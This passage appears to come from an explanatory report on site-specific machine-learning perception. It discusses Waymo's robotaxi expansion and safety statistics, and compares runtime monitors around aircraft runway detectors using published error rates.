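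The service also expands within cities. In Denver it started in a few neighbourhoods. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across San Diego, Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando and the Bay Area within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The operator can enforce a service area as an ODD because it decides which trips to accept. The airline with twelve airports has the same advantage as long as its aircraft never divert.

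Waymo says that local nuances are "becoming fewer with every city". The experiments on site diversity make this plausible, but the company gives no count. The number of software changes each new city required would be good evidence, and stronger than the time from first drive to public opening, which also depends on permits.

Operators' safety figures are weaker evidence about a new city than about the cities they come from. When Waymo entered Denver, it cited a reduction in crashes of up to 94% compared with human drivers, an estimate based on cities where it already operated. Waymo (2026) also estimates that its cars have prevented 841 crashes with injuries and have driven 270 million miles in total. These figures imply that human drivers would have had at least 3.1 such crashes per million miles.

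If human drivers in a new city crashed at that rate, they would have less than a 5% chance of driving a million miles without an injury crash. A robotaxi fleet that drove a million miles there without one would therefore have shown, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than human drivers in that city. Showing that it was as safe there as in Phoenix would take many times the distance, because the cars crash much less often than human drivers. Until then, passengers in a new city rely partly on evidence from other cities and partly on Waymo's safety review before deployment.

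A developer could instead aim for a system that drives anywhere without local preparation, but public services offer little evidence of how well that would work. InsideEVs reported that Tesla had robotaxis in only two markets in late 2025, with safety monitors aboard. In July 2026, Tesla was still entering new places a few at a time. A service with a person ready to intervene does not show how the software would perform alone on an unfamiliar street.

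The comparison with Waymo also depends on whether local data are used for training the model, for testing it before anyone depends on it, or for both. Developers might some day not need local training data, if a model trained on enough cities performs well on any street. Local testing is harder to give up, because without it a problem caused by a local peculiarity would first appear with passengers in the car.

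### Three monitors around a runway detector

Dario and colleagues arranged three runtime monitors in sequence around a runway detector.

The first checks the operating domain by comparing the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and at most 10 degrees of roll. It needs readings from other sensors, but its rules are simple enough for engineers to verify.

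The second monitor checks whether the image resembles the training images. It measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. Each measure has a normal range, calculated from the training images with the extremes left out. If any of the four falls outside its range, the monitor rejects the image before the detector runs.

The third monitor runs after the detector and examines the values in the network's last layer before the output. The researchers collected these values for correct detections in training, sorted them into groups and drew a box around each group, with an upper and lower limit for every value. The monitor rejects any new detection whose values fall outside all the boxes.

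The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways not used in training. The detector missed the runway or drew a false or badly placed box on 20.2% of the images. The table, calculated from the published rates, shows how each monitor responded to these errors.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Detector errors stopped | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
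| Likeness to training images | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

The three checks together rejected 41% of the images and stopped 48% of the errors, whereas rejecting 41% of the images at random would stop 41% of the errors. They also rejected 31% of all images even though the detector had handled those images correctly. The likeness check did hardly better than chance. The check on internal values was the most efficient and achieved most of the reduction in the error rate by itself.

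The table is somewhat unfair to the first monitor, whose job is to keep the system within its stated limits even if the detector would have worked outside them. An aircraft on a normal approach would rarely trigger it. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the principle, and conclude that such systems are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

They then degraded the images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. With medium ordinary blur, the detector failed on 42% of the images, and the likeness check rejected all of them, including those the detector got right. Medium frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, to 38.6%, but the likeness check rejected only 19.4% of those images, about the same share as when they were clean.

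A repainted threshold or a new hangar could probably get past the check in the same way, because neither has to change an image's overall brightness or amount of edges by much. Unfamiliar runways can also get past it. The check accepted four images in five, even though all 79 runways were new to the detector. None of the three monitors tests whether the detector was trained on the runway in view, so a system limited to known sites would also need that test.

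### Fitting the corners to the known runway

Another kind of monitor uses facts about the runway that do not come from training images. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained networks to locate a runway's four corners and to predict a standard deviation for each coordinate. The training penalises both large predicted uncertainty and errors that are large relative to it, so a network scores best when its predicted uncertainty matches its actual errors.

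The monitor adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to reject a signal that disagrees with the others:

1. It finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four predicted corners, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
2. It calculates where the runway's surveyed corners would appear in the image from that position.
3. It measures the gaps between these points and the network's corners, divides each by the predicted standard deviation, and adds up the squares, with a correction for the fitting.
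4. If the total is above a set limit, it rejects the measurement.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and the fit uses up six of them, three for position and three for attitude. Only two independent quantities are left to check. If the predicted margins are right, the total exceeds a limit L by chance with this probability:

false alarm rate = e^(−L/2)

A limit of 13.8 thus gives one false alarm in a thousand images.

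On 1,261 held-out images, the networks placed corners an average of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels from their true positions, in crops 224 pixels wide. The researchers examined one network's margins, found them slightly too narrow, and suggest widening them by about 20%. That network had also made a common kind of mistake, placing the far end of a runway 184 metres too close. When the researchers imposed the same mistake on every held-out image, the resulting totals were clearly separate from the normal ones. The test shows that the monitor can detect a gross error in part of the outline, but not how small an error it can detect.

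With only two quantities to check, the monitor in effect tests whether the four points could be the corners of a rectangle with the right ratio of length to width. If the network places all the corners slightly too low, the error shifts the fit's estimate of the aircraft's pitch and the total stays small. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor cannot detect errors that all the corners share. Taking the attitude from a separate sensor would help, because the fit would then have only three unknowns, leaving five quantities to check.

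The researchers split the *LARD* images at random, so the held-out images probably show the same runways as the training images. The good margins are therefore evidence about known sites. At unseen runways, Daedalean's network made errors about 3.4 times as large as expected from its margins.

If the corner network were as overconfident at a new runway, and its errors at the four corners were independent, the monitor would reject about 55% of the images there, and the pilot would soon learn not to trust the system. But Daedalean's network also made a consistent vertical error at unseen runways, which the monitor would miss because it looks like a change in pitch.

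### From brittle to benign

One condition of benign specialisation is that the system either stays at its known sites or detects that it has left them. A monitor can meet this condition fairly easily, using a position check for the twelve airports and service areas for robotaxis.

The other condition is that the system still performs well after ordinary changes at those sites. This is much harder to ensure with a monitor, because the system is in the right place and only the scene has changed. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of images of a runway in tests, and on 20% after crews repaint it. If a monitor stops half of the errors, the system still acts on wrong detections in 10% of images, ten times the failure rate in the tests.

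Memorisation could also defeat the check against the runway's shape. If the crews move the threshold and nobody updates the coordinates in the database, the output of a network that reads the new paint correctly will not match the database, and the monitor will raise an alarm if the move is large enough. A network that has memorised the runway may go on marking the old threshold, and the monitor will accept this error because it matches the database.

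An operator with a fixed list of sites can also track the history of each one. The airline could record how often each monitor rejects images at each of its runways. If the rejection rate at one runway rises from 2% to 15% within a week while the others stay the same, something there has probably changed, just as a jump in recalls suggests that an X-ray machine has been altered. A system meant to work anywhere has no such baseline on its first visit to a site.

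This method depends on flights that have already encountered the change. For planned work, the operator can act sooner, as Waymo now tries to do with freeway closures. The airline could remove a runway from the system's list on the day crews are due to repaint it, and restore it after pilots have flown a few approaches with the system running but not in use.
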